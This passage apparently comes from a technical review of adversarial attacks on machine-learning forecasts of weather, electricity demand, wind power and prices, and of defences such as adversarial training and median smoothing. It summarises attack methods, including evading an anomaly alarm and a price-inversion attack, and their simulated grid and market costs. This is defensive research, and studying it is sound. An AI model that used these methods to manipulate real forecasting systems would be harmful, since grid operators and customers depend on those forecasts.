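| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

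In an eighth experiment, participants labelled the abstract patterns themselves instead of guessing the network's answer, and average agreement was again about 10%.

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random agrees with the network on one picture on average. A participant who agreed on two therefore counted as above chance, as did half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

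How often people agreed with the network also depended on which wrong labels they were offered. In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, a "volcano", but "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp" suited it about as well. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

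In a further experiment with new static-like pictures, people's agreement with the network fell to chance. Another test used 20 pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the wrong labels were plausible.

People can evidently pick out some of the features networks use, but this is weak evidence that people would make the same mistakes as networks. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture. They attributed this partly to the limits of human eyesight, since such a change is often too small for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks are also fooled by changes to an object's colour or pose, which are easy to see.

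### Equal information, time and answer options

These disagreements are largely about whether the people and the networks had the same task. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that a fair comparison should put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, and adapt the task to each. He also distinguishes performance from competence, according to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. For example, a person without their glasses may fail to identify a dog even though they know what dogs look like.

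In the panda example, the network receives exact pixel values that a monitor may not display, so a person's correct answer does not prove that they would also be right if they saw the same information. Viewing time matters because perturbations that misled people who had 63 milliseconds to look generally did not mislead people who had unlimited time. The answer options matter because choosing between "volcano" and "bagel" is much easier than choosing between "volcano" and "table lamp".

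Researchers must test people and models under equal conditions to find out whether they process information in the same way. A forecasting centre is usually more interested in the practical question of whether its staff would catch a bad forecast. A test of this should give forecasters whatever they use at work, including radar, earlier forecasts and other models, even though the learned model sees none of these. A good result would show that forecasters can catch bad forecasts with their usual tools, but not that human judgement is inherently more robust.

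### What "imperceptible" means for a forecast

Forecasters look at charts, which show only a small part of the data, rather than the millions of values that go into GenCast. Suppose a chart displays a region 4,000 km wide on a screen 40 cm across, and the temperature changes by 1 °C every 100 km. A change of 0.02 °C, the larger of the two possible readings of the budget in the GenCast attack, moves a temperature line by 2 km. On the screen this is 0.2 mm, or roughly one pixel, which is too small to see however skilled the forecaster is.

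Calling a change to a forecast's inputs "imperceptible" has to mean that it passes a stated check. If the check is automatic, the tester should name it and give its detection and false-alarm rates. If an expert inspects the data, the tester should state which charts the expert saw, for how long, and how often they flagged altered cases and unaltered ones.

Automated checks and human inspection can catch different problems in an input. If a wind sensor reports exactly 8.3 metres per second for six hours, a range check will accept the readings, but a person looking at the flat line will probably be suspicious. A statistical test may easily detect a slight increase in noise across a whole grid that a person couldn't see on any chart.

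A person can see every number in a short series and still have no reason to suspect that one was changed. If someone changes a share price from 100.00 to 100.16, the new price is visible but looks ordinary. This is another difference from photographs, where viewers know what a clean picture normally looks like.

The altered forecast is often easier to judge than the altered input, so a test of expert inspection has to include the output charts. Some altered forecasts are easier to judge than others. In the GenCast tests, the false cold around the North Sea would have been much easier to spot than the weakening of Cyclone Amphan.

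The three claims about people also mean something different for forecasters. A forecaster may overlook an altered input but still reject the forecast it produces, or notice something odd but still move their own forecast towards the model's. Human review adds little protection if forecasters and the model tend to fail on the same days.

As an invented example, suppose a model and a forecaster each miss 20 of 200 storms. If their errors are independent, they miss about two of the same storms. If their error consistency is 0.5, they miss 11 of the same storms. The forecaster is equally accurate in both cases, but as a backup would catch about 18 of the model's 20 misses in the first case and only nine in the second.

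### An experiment with forecasters

All the experiments above used pictures, and none involved a weather forecaster or an electricity analyst working with altered data. Researchers could adapt the same methods to such a test fairly easily.

A possible version would recruit 40 working forecasters and use 24 past weather situations with known outcomes. Each situation would have four versions:

1. The original analysis and the model's forecast from it.
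2. An analysis with an adversarial perturbation, and the resulting forecast.
3. An analysis with the same perturbation moved to the wrong place, and the resulting forecast. This copies the upside-down control.
4. An analysis with an ordinary fault, such as a drifting sensor, and the resulting forecast.

Each forecaster would see every situation once, with six in each version. They would have ten minutes per case, using their usual software, to give the probability of a specific event, such as wind above 25 metres per second in one city. Half the forecasters would see only the learned model's charts, and the other half would also have recent observations and a physics-based forecast. Comparing the two halves would show how much the extra information helps.

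The forecasters should not know during this stage which cases are altered, or how many, because manipulation would be rare in daily work and people who expect it look much harder. The forecasters would consent beforehand to a study in which some of the model guidance could be wrong. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the alterations and ask the forecasters to review the charts again and mark the cases they thought were altered.

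The probabilities from the first stage would show whether the perturbation affected the forecasters, and the second stage would show whether they could notice it. The researchers would have to report false alarms as well as detections. Scoring the forecasters and the model against the real outcomes would show whether they failed on the same cases.

Forty forecasters with six cases each would give 240 answers per version. A difference of 10 percentage points between two versions would be about twice its standard error, or somewhat less because answers from the same person, or about the same storm, tend to be similar. The experiment could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one. To study rare but serious mistakes, the researchers would need several forecasting centres to take part.

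## Measuring what a wrong forecast costs

An operator cannot decide how much to spend on checking without knowing what a bad forecast would cost. The usual error measures, mean absolute error and mean squared error, don't capture this cost. They treat a forecast that is 3% too high the same as one that is 3% too low, although one can cost much more than the other.

### Buying electricity a day ahead

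In a hypothetical example, a utility needs 1,000 megawatts (MW) in a certain hour. It buys the forecast amount the day before, at 80 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the forecast is 3% too low, the utility has to buy the missing 30 MW at the last minute for 300 euros per MWh instead of 80, so the error costs 30 × (300 − 80) = 6,600 euros for the hour. If the forecast is 3% too high, the utility sells the surplus 30 MW at 40 euros per MWh and loses 30 × (80 − 40) = 1,200 euros.

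Both errors are 30 MW, but forecasting too low costs 5.5 times as much as forecasting too high. An opponent who wants to harm the utility would therefore push the forecast down. An attack that maximises squared error might push it up if that were easier, and the tester would then see less than a fifth of the possible damage.

To look for the costliest change, the tester can replace the loss in the formula for worst-case error with the extra cost of the decision:

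extra cost = C(decision based on f(x + δ), y) − C(decision based on f(x), y)

Here C is the cost of a decision once the actual outcome, y, is known. The result is negative if the attack improves the decision.

The utility can reduce its costs by buying more than the forecast amount. Suppose its forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 MW. A shortage costs 220 euros per MWh and a surplus costs 40, so the cheapest policy is to buy enough to cover demand in about 85% of cases (220/(220 + 40)), or about 31 MW more than the forecast. The average cost of errors then falls from about 3,100 euros an hour to about 1,850.

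The extra purchase also reduces the cost of an attack. If an attacker lowers every forecast by 30 MW, the average cost rises to about 7,250 euros an hour without the extra purchase, but only to about 3,060 with it.

### False temperatures and the power grid

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, were among the first to study how an attack on a forecast's inputs affects the running of a power system. They trained three types of neural network on Swiss electricity demand from 2015 to 2017. The attack altered only the temperature forecasts for Swiss cities, which came from an online weather service and would be easier for an intruder to access than the operator's own records.

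The attacker did not know the networks' parameters. In one version of the attack, the attacker computed the perturbation on a substitute model, and in the other, the attacker estimated the gradient by querying the real model. The attacker in the first version still knew the type of network and had the same training data as the operator.

Changing the temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) raised the average percentage error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Even changes of at most 1 °F moved one network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. Demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

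Chen, Tan and Zhang then used the forecasts to run a simulated system of seven generators. Each day, software chose which generators to switch on for the next day, with a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Only those generators were available to meet the actual demand.

Forecasts that were too high wasted money. Small temperature changes mostly added start-up costs, but on some days larger changes added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

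Forecasts that were too low caused shortages. With temperature changes of up to 4 °F, the substitute-model attack led to power cuts on 19 of 70 days and the query attack on 22. Generators could not raise their output fast enough to follow demand on 63 days under the substitute-model attack and 60 under the query attack. The published frequencies do not include a run with unaltered forecasts, so it is unclear how many of these failures the attacks caused.

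The simulation also left out transmission line limits, which would probably have made the damage worse, and imports and late start-ups, which would have reduced it. It is good evidence that a small temperature change can matter to a grid, but the frequency of power cuts it produced applies only to this simplified system.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) used data from the Texas grid and found that a 5% attack on the demand forecast raised the cost of generation over a quarter by about $200 million, or roughly 17%. A 3% attack generally raised costs but lowered them in some hours. The paper proposes using batteries to offset part of the damage.

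A wrong forecast can also have physical consequences. After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages and need to know how much power each group will draw. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how altered weather data could distort this forecast, so that the operators' plan reconnects more demand than the damaged grid can supply.

Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, look for the smallest change in demand that leaves a grid with no workable generation schedule. The usual test instead limits the size of the change and measures the damage. Their method gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the smallest change, and they applied it to small and medium-sized test grids. They change demand directly, without a forecasting model. A tester could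 check whether any permitted change to a model's inputs moves its forecast that far.

### Attacks on wind power forecasts

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of model that forecast wind power eight hours ahead. The first was an LSTM, trained separately for each of ten Australian wind farms on past output and forecast wind speeds. The second was a CNN that used maps of forecast wind speed to predict wind power for all of Germany.

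The attacker had white-box access and could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the forecast rise, fall, stay constant or follow a zigzag.

Heinrich and colleagues scored robustness in two parts:

performance score = e^(1 − attacked error / clean error)

target score = e^(1 − distance to target before the attack / distance after it)

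Each score has a maximum of 1, which means the attack did no harm. An attack that doubles the error gives a performance score of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and so does one that halves the distance to the target. The total score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model needs to do well on both.

The table gives errors as a percentage of installed capacity. The errors under attack are for untargeted attacks, and the total scores cover the four targeted attacks.

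| Training and measure | LSTM, single farms | CNN, all of Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean error | 12.90% | 5.24% |
| Ordinary training, error with random noise | 13.01% | 5.22% |
| Ordinary training, attacked error | 15.30% | 46.18% |
| Ordinary training, total score | 0.86–0.90 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Adversarial training, clean error | 13.24% | 6.22% |
| Adversarial training, attacked error | 14.99% | 7.77% |
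| Adversarial training, total score | 0.90–0.93 | 0.69–0.79 |

A wind change of 0.5 metres per second should alter the output of a typical turbine by at most 10% of its maximum, so the CNN's response was far too large to be physically correct. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the CNN is more vulnerable than the LSTM because it has more inputs. It reads five maps of 8,500 points for each hour it forecasts, so an attacker can combine many small changes, while the LSTM has only a few wind speeds to alter. In one example, the attacker needed changes 20 times larger to steer the LSTM to a chosen target, and the altered wind speeds then often resembled the false power forecast, as is physically correct.

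Adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) protected the CNN well against attacks but made it less accurate when there was no attack. If cost is proportional to error, adversarial training lowers the total cost only if attacks affect more than about 2.5% of hours. The threshold could be lower, since very large errors usually cost disproportionately more.

Heinrich and colleagues measured only forecast error and did not simulate a market or a grid. Germany had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021, so an error of 46% would be almost 30 gigawatts, and control room operators would probably reject such a forecast. An attacker could avoid this by keeping the forecast within a believable range. The CNN was also very vulnerable to such attacks, with total scores of 0.10 or less before adversarial training.

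### When the larger error costs less

Kortmann and Cramer (2026) show in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* that forecast error can be misleading. They simulated factories that save money by shifting electricity use from expensive hours to cheap ones. The factories planned each day using a neural network's forecast of German day-ahead prices. An attacker with white-box access altered the network's inputs, which were the previous day's prices and the forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power.

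One attack tried to move the price forecast as far as possible from its original values. The other, the mirror attack, tried to turn the day's prices upside down:

target price = daily mean − 3 × (forecast price − daily mean)

If the mean is 80 euros, an hour with a forecast of 60 gets a target of 140, and an hour with a forecast of 100 gets a target of 20. The first attack changed the forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack but cost the factories less.

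This happened because the first attack tended to raise or lower the whole day's prices together. In an invented example, a factory needs 1 MWh and can run in either of two hours, with true prices of 60 and 100 euros. If the forecast is 110 and 150, both prices are wrong by 50, but the factory still picks the cheaper hour and loses nothing. If the forecast is 82 and 78, both prices are wrong by only 22, but the factory picks the wrong hour and pays 40 euros more.

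Kortmann and Cramer also modelled four real types of electrolysis plant. The table shows how much each plant saved through flexible operation in November 2024 and how much the mirror attack added to its costs. The budget ε is in standard deviations of the inputs.

| Plant | Savings without an attack | Extra cost, ε = 0.1 | Extra cost, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
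| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The plants lost between 4% and 7% of their savings at the smaller attack budget. At the larger one, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate. In a separate test of a general factory model, the attack did much less harm in summer, apparently because solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern that is hard to reverse.

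Kortmann and Cramer conclude that attacks small enough to escape notice do limited damage. But they chose the size limit for such attacks, ε = 0.1, by looking at plots of the altered inputs, and did not test whether plant operators or a detector would notice the changes. They also acknowledge that the mirror attack is a rule of thumb. An attack found by a search that used the factory's actual costs might do more damage.

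Such a search is difficult with gradients because a factory's schedule stays the same until the forecast changes enough to make another schedule look cheaper, and then switches abruptly. The slope of the cost is therefore zero almost everywhere, as in the earlier example of a model that rounds its inputs. The tester can instead use a target such as the mirrored prices, or try many perturbations and compute the cost of each.

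Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, also found that forecast error is a poor guide to operating losses, although they studied poisoned training data. Changing one part of the forecast period at a time and recalculating the operating cost, as they did, would help any tester see which hours matter most.

### Road traffic and automated trading

Su and colleagues raised the mean squared error of road traffic forecasts by 9.5% on average, which is less than 5% in root mean squared error. They did not simulate what anyone would do with the forecasts. Suppose a motorway operator opens an extra lane when it expects more than 1,800 vehicles an hour. Lowering a night-time forecast from 600 to 400 has no effect, while lowering a rush-hour forecast from 1,820 to 1,780 keeps the lane closed. To measure the harm, a tester would have to count such wrong decisions and estimate the delay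 each one caused.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues simulated the trading decision in their share-price tests, where price changes of 0.16%, chosen with knowledge of future returns, made a trading strategy lose money. A real trading firm also has limits that don't depend on the forecast. If it stops trading for the day after losing 20,000 euros, for example, a more extreme false forecast can't make it lose much more, unless prices jump before it can sell.

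### What reserves, price limits and operators would absorb

The Swiss, Texas, factory and share-price studies simulate a decision based on the forecast, and the work on blackouts does the same for restoration plans. Heinrich, Su and Kirman Tokgoz, with their colleagues, measure only forecast error. Imgrund and colleagues mention economic harm from false wind forecasts as a possible goal, but measured only the change in the weather forecast. The main results for the energy repair system of Shi and colleagues cover detection, repaired inputs and speed, not money saved.

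Even the studies that simulate a decision include few of the protections that a real operator has. Reserves are the most direct protection, but their effect depends on their size and how the operator sets it. In the Swiss simulation, the reserve was 3% of *forecast* demand. If actual demand is 8,000 MW and an attack lowers the forecast to 7,000 MW, the reserve shrinks from 240 to 210 MW while the system needs an extra 1,000 MW. A fixed reserve would not shrink with the forecast, but 240 MW would still be far too little.

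A price limit caps the bill for a wrong forecast. Suppose the late price in the utility example rises to 3,000 euros per MWh in a severe shortage. The missing 30 MW then costs the utility an extra 87,600 euros an hour, or 27,600 if the market has a limit of 1,000 euros per MWh. But if no generator has power to sell, some customers lose their supply with or without the limit.

Operators can also correct a bad forecast during the day, as actual demand becomes known. If the utility's forecast is 30 MW too low for 24 hours and nobody reacts, the error costs 158,400 euros. If the staff notice in time to buy power at 100 euros per MWh from the fourth hour on, the cost falls to 32,400 euros. They have much less opportunity to correct the forecast when an attack lasts only an hour.

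Overriding the forecast can also cost money. If the staff buy an extra 30 MW as a precaution, the utility loses 1,200 euros an hour if the forecast was right and saves 6,600 euros an hour if it was 30 MW too low. The extra purchase is therefore worthwhile if the staff think there is more than about a 15% chance that the forecast is too low by that amount.

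## Making the model itself less sensitive

A developer can also try to make the model's forecasts less sensitive to small input changes. The usual methods are to train the model on altered inputs, average its forecasts over many noisy copies of the input, or combine it with other models.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average error on past data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average *worst-case* error. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) set out the standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

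minimise over θ the average of [max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters. Each training step has an inner search and an outer update:

1. Take a batch of past inputs with known outcomes.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and search for a harmful perturbation of each input, usually with PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed inputs, using the real outcomes.
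4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce this loss.

The next batch needs a new search because the parameters have changed.

For a linear model, the inner search can be solved exactly, because the worst perturbation adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the absolute error. In an invented example, two models estimate wind speed from the pressure difference between two barometers. Model A multiplies the difference by 10 and has an average error of 0.5 metres per second. Model B multiplies it by 4 and has an average error of 0.8. If an attacker can change each barometer reading by up to 0.05 hPa, A's average error can reach 0.5 + 0.05 × (10 + 10) = 1.5, and B's can reach 0.8 + 0.05 × (4 + 4) = 1.2. Adversarial training would therefore choose B, whereas ordinary training would choose A because its error is lower when the readings are unchanged.

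With a budget below 0.025 hPa, A is better even under attack. A developer who sets ε too high therefore gives up accuracy for protection against changes that no opponent could make.

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once and backwards once. If the inner search uses ten steps of PGD, it adds ten more runs in each direction, so training takes about 11 times as much computing. Developers can reduce the total by training normally first and using adversarial training only for fine-tuning. A one-step search only doubles the computing, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast Is Better than Free* that such training can suddenly fail, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but not PGD.

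### The possible loss of accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that on some tasks, there is a trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness. In their artificial two-class problem, one input indicates the right class, say, 95% of the time, and small perturbations cannot change it. Thousands of other inputs each contain a very weak hint. Combined, these hints are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. Any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on clean data can then be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

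Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that pictures of different classes in common image datasets are much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

A similar argument applies to a forecast if small changes in the inputs barely change the true outcome. This is true of wind power, so a model can forecast it accurately without being as sensitive as the CNN that Heinrich and colleagues attacked. But adversarial training made that CNN less accurate on clean inputs.

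Adversarial training can also teach a model to suppress real error growth in longer weather forecasts. It compares the forecast from a perturbed starting state with the weather that followed the original state, even when the real atmosphere would have amplified the perturbation. The model's ensemble forecasts could then become too narrow. A developer could instead use a physics-based model to compute a new target for each perturbed state, but every training step would then require far more computation.

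### Training on noise and simulated faults

Training on random noise takes almost no extra computation because it needs no search. In a linear model, noise with standard deviation σ in each input adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error. For the earlier model with 10,000 weights of ±0.01, noise of 0.02 adds only 0.0004, so training on it would hardly reduce the weights, even though the worst perturbation of 0.02 in each input moves the output by 2.0.

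Noise can help more when the model has few inputs and the noise is large. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* tests training DeepAR, which reads 56 to 120 past values, with noise of 10% of each reading. The noise-trained models mostly did much better than ordinary ones at every attack size. They were also more accurate on clean data, probably because the noise reduced overfitting. Average error fell from 0.024 to 0.018 for exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 for road traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 for electricity.

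For ordinary faults, the developer can add copies of past inputs to the training set, altered to imitate gaps, stuck sensors or slow drifts, and keep the correct outcomes. The model can then learn to depend on other inputs when one fails. This may not help with faults missing from the training set. Geirhos and colleagues found that training image networks on other distortions hardly prepared them for a new type of noise.

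| Added to the training data | Extra computing | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Almost none | Independent sensor errors | Coordinated changes to many inputs |
| Simulated faults | Little | Faults like those in the maintenance log | New kinds of fault |
| Adversarial perturbations | About 11 times the usual total with ten-step PGD | The worst changes within the chosen budget | Larger or differently shaped changes |

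A developer can mix all three in one training run, but has to test each kind of protection separately.

### A comparison on related series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* compares several defences on DeepVAR, a network that forecasts ten related series together. The attacker tries to spoil the forecast of one or two series by altering only the others.

The adversarial version, called mini-max training, replaces the step-by-step search with a second network that generates perturbations. Training alternates between this network, which learns to increase the forecast error, and the forecasting model, which learns to make good forecasts despite the perturbations. The other defences are noise training and smoothing, which averages the noise-trained model's forecasts over many noisy copies of the input.

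The table shows the weighted quantile loss, an error measure for forecast distributions (lower is better). In the electricity tests, the attack alters randomly chosen series, so the limit on how many it alters holds only on average.

| Data and number of series the attack may alter | No defence | Noise training | Noise training and smoothing | Mini-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, none | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
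| Traffic, 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, none | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| Electricity, 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Mini-max training kept the loss under the largest traffic attack only slightly above its value without an attack. The electricity results are much less consistent. When the attack could alter one series, all three defended models did worse than the undefended one, and when it could alter three, mini-max training gave the worst result. Smoothing added little to noise training in most cases.

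Some of these differences may be due to chance or a weak search by the attack. For example, the undefended traffic model's loss fell from 0.228 to 0.215 when the attack could alter three series, but a good attack should not lower the loss. The defended models' lower losses on unaltered data are more consistent and again suggest that the original model was overfitted.

### Training against an attacker who avoids an alarm

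Anand and Pappas studied adversarial training with a different limit on the attacker, who may change the readings by any amount that does not set off an alarm. During training, the inner search stops just before the alarm would sound. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which summarises past readings in a short list of numbers called the state and updates it at each time step.

The data were one customer's hourly electricity consumption, with 84 readings used to forecast the next 12 hours. One alarm used an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings into two numbers and tries to reconstruct the readings from them. Unusual readings give a large reconstruction error. The other alarm compared each reading with earlier forecasts of it. A third version of the training used an ordinary size limit.

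| Limit on the attacker | Clean error | Attack size (L2) | Attacked error | Attacked error divided by attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.36 | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-error alarm | 46.20 | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Size limit | 46.35 | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

Anand and Pappas report that training with an alarm can reduce attacked error by up to 10%. For the electricity data, this figure compares attacked error divided by attack size, which was 0.35 with the autoencoder alarm and 0.39 with the size limit. The unrounded errors give a reduction of about 9%. The attacked error itself was 46% higher with the alarm, because the alarm let through a larger attack. Dividing by attack size makes the comparison fair only if error grows in proportion to attack size. The electricity results also omit the attacked error before adversarial training, so they do not show how much the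 training helped.

Three other datasets include this comparison. Adversarial training with the autoencoder alarm lowered the error under attack by 5% for San Francisco traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for US births. But for river flow, the error on unaltered data fell even more, from 10.62 to 7.35, so the error added by the attack rose from 1.44 to 2.75. The model became more accurate overall but also more sensitive to the attack. Extra training on unaltered data might have produced the same gain in accuracy.

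They also tested an attack that needs no access to the model. The attacker assumes that the forecast is proportional to the input, and scales all the readings up or down until the forecast error is just below the alarm threshold. Suppose the actual outcomes have an L2 norm of 1,000 and the alarm sounds when the forecast error reaches 400. If the forecaster is normally accurate, the attacker can multiply every reading by almost 1.4. The calculation uses the actual outcomes, so a real attacker would have to estimate them.

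This simple attack caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. In the river-flow test, the error under PGD was 8.89, below the reported clean error, so PGD's search had probably failed. A weak search also produces poor training data, because the model learns to resist only the perturbations that the search finds.

Raising every reading by 40% is a large perturbation, and training a model to ignore it completely would be wrong. If demand really has risen by 40%, a good forecast should rise too.

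### Limiting how strongly the model can respond

A developer can also calculate a limit on the model's sensitivity, called the Lipschitz constant. This is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is 3, an input change with an L2 norm of 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3, whichever attack produced the input change.

Anand and Pappas derived this constant exactly for a Spacetime model with its nonlinear parts removed. This model is a matrix of weights, H, that turns past readings into forecasts. The constant is H's largest singular value, and the corresponding singular vector is the worst perturbation.

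Their formula also shows which parts of the model make it sensitive. The forecasting part repeatedly multiplies its state by the same matrix, so small differences can grow as they do in autoregressive weather models. A difference that grows 5% an hour, for example, is 10.4 times as large after 48 hours. If the part that reads the past data has a similar problem, long input windows also make the model more sensitive. In small experiments with a noisy wave, the error under attack rose with both the input length and the forecast length, as predicted. Developers can therefore look for unstable matrices before running any attack.

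Exact constants are hard to compute for deep nonlinear networks. Multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper bound, but it is usually too high because the layers rarely all reach their maximum for the same input. For example, ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if the real maximum is 5. Tighter methods exist, but *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* notes that they have worked only for networks of moderate size.

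### Certificates from median smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can move the output beyond a stated bound. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, obtained certificates without examining the inside of the model. Their method, median smoothing, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
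2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Use the median of the results as the forecast.

Suppose an attacker changes the input by an L2 distance of 0.5σ. The noisy copies of the altered input still overlap greatly with those of the original. Because the noise is normally distributed, any result with a probability of 30.9% before the change has a probability of at most 50% afterwards. Forecasts below the original 30.9th percentile therefore make up at most half of the new forecasts, so the new median cannot fall below that percentile. By the same reasoning, it cannot rise above the original 69.1st percentile.

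For a total change of up to ε, the two percentiles are

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ (phi) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ε equals σ, they are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. In an invented example, a demand model's noisy forecasts have a median of 5,000 MW, with 4,950 MW at the 30.9th percentile and 5,050 MW at the 69.1st. No change of up to 0.5σ can move the median forecast outside that range.

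Averaging the forecasts would give a weaker guarantee, because a few extreme results can change a mean greatly, and the proof has to allow for every output the model could produce. If demand can be anywhere from 0 to 10,000 MW and the mean forecast is 5,000 MW, the same change of 0.5σ gives a certified range of 3,085 to 6,915 MW, even if the noisy forecasts agree closely.

The L2 budget limits the total change across all the inputs. If a budget of 0.5σ is spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, each input can change by only 0.5σ/√10,000 = 0.005σ. When σ is 1 °C, this is 0.005 °C per reading, far less than ordinary thermometer error.

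Increasing σ widens the budget but also makes the noisy forecasts more varied. For a linear model, the two effects cancel. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights of ±0.01, a change of 0.02 in every input has an L2 norm of 2.0, and the certified limit on the output change is 2.0 for any σ. This limit is correct, because the worst perturbation moves the output by 2.0, but it gives an operator no extra protection. Smoothing makes a model less sensitive only where its response is uneven, for example where it reacts sharply to one pattern.

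Chiang and colleagues tested the method on programs that find objects in pictures. Each answer required running the model on 2,000 noisy copies of the picture. Average precision, a standard accuracy score for this task, fell from 48.7% to about 32% on clean pictures, and certified average precision was only about 4%. An actual attack within the budget reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so the certificate was probably much too pessimistic.

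A forecast of several values needs a range for each one. Chiang and colleagues certify every output separately, and the same method could certify each hour of a demand forecast. The certificate bounds how far an attack can move the forecast, but it does not show that the original forecast was accurate.

### Smoothing a whole distribution

For forecasts that are probability distributions, *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* draws a sample path from the forecast for each noisy copy of the input and pools the samples. Its certificate limits the Wasserstein distance between the distributions forecast before and after the input changes, which here is the average difference between their corresponding quantiles.

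The simplest form of the result applies to very small changes. If the pooled forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the average quantile moves by at most s/σ for each unit of L2 change in the input. With s = 100 MW and σ = 50 MW, an input change of 1 MW moves the quantiles by at most 2 MW on average. Another version covers larger changes, but its limits are looser.

A developer can add smoothing to a finished model without retraining it. In tests, smoothing an ordinary DeepAR model usually reduced its error under moderate and large attacks, but sometimes increased it slightly under small ones. Smoothing a model trained with noise often gave the best results under large attacks.

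*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* gives a guarantee for perturbations of any size. The probability that the forecasts fall below any chosen levels can change by at most √d/σ times the L2 size of the perturbation, where d is the number of series. For ten series, this limit reaches 100% when the perturbation is about a third of σ, so the guarantee is uninformative for perturbations of that size or larger.

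### Large weather models and foundation models

Imgrund and colleagues did not try adversarial training on GenCast because they expected it to require too much computation or to make the model less accurate than physics-based forecasting. Their attack on a two-day forecast takes 400 denoiser runs, with gradients. Adversarial training would need a similar search for every training example, whereas ordinary GenCast training needs one run per example. Even a ten-step search would need 80 runs per example.

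A developer could apply adversarial training only to a small parameter correction, like those Vonich and Hakim fitted to GraphCast. Training a correction with 0.25% as many parameters as the model would reduce the memory needed for the update, but the inner search would still have to run the full model.

Certificates are even less practical at this scale. Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no certifiably robust weather model existed. GenCast takes more than ten million input values, so their full attack budget, taken as 0.25% of the background error in each value, has a total L2 size of about eight times that error. For this to equal 0.5σ, the developer would have to add noise about 16 times as large as the background error to every value, or about 450 times as large as that error if the budget means the larger change of 7%. At the 40 minutes NOAA's AIGFS takes for a 16-day forecast,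 the 2,000 runs needed for one smoothed forecast would take 56 days unless many computers shared the work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that time-series foundation models may be more robust if they are structurally sparse, for example by using only part of the network for each input, or if they are pretrained on several tasks instead of forecasting alone. The six models they compared also differ in many other ways, so confirming the cause would require comparing models that differ in only one of these features.

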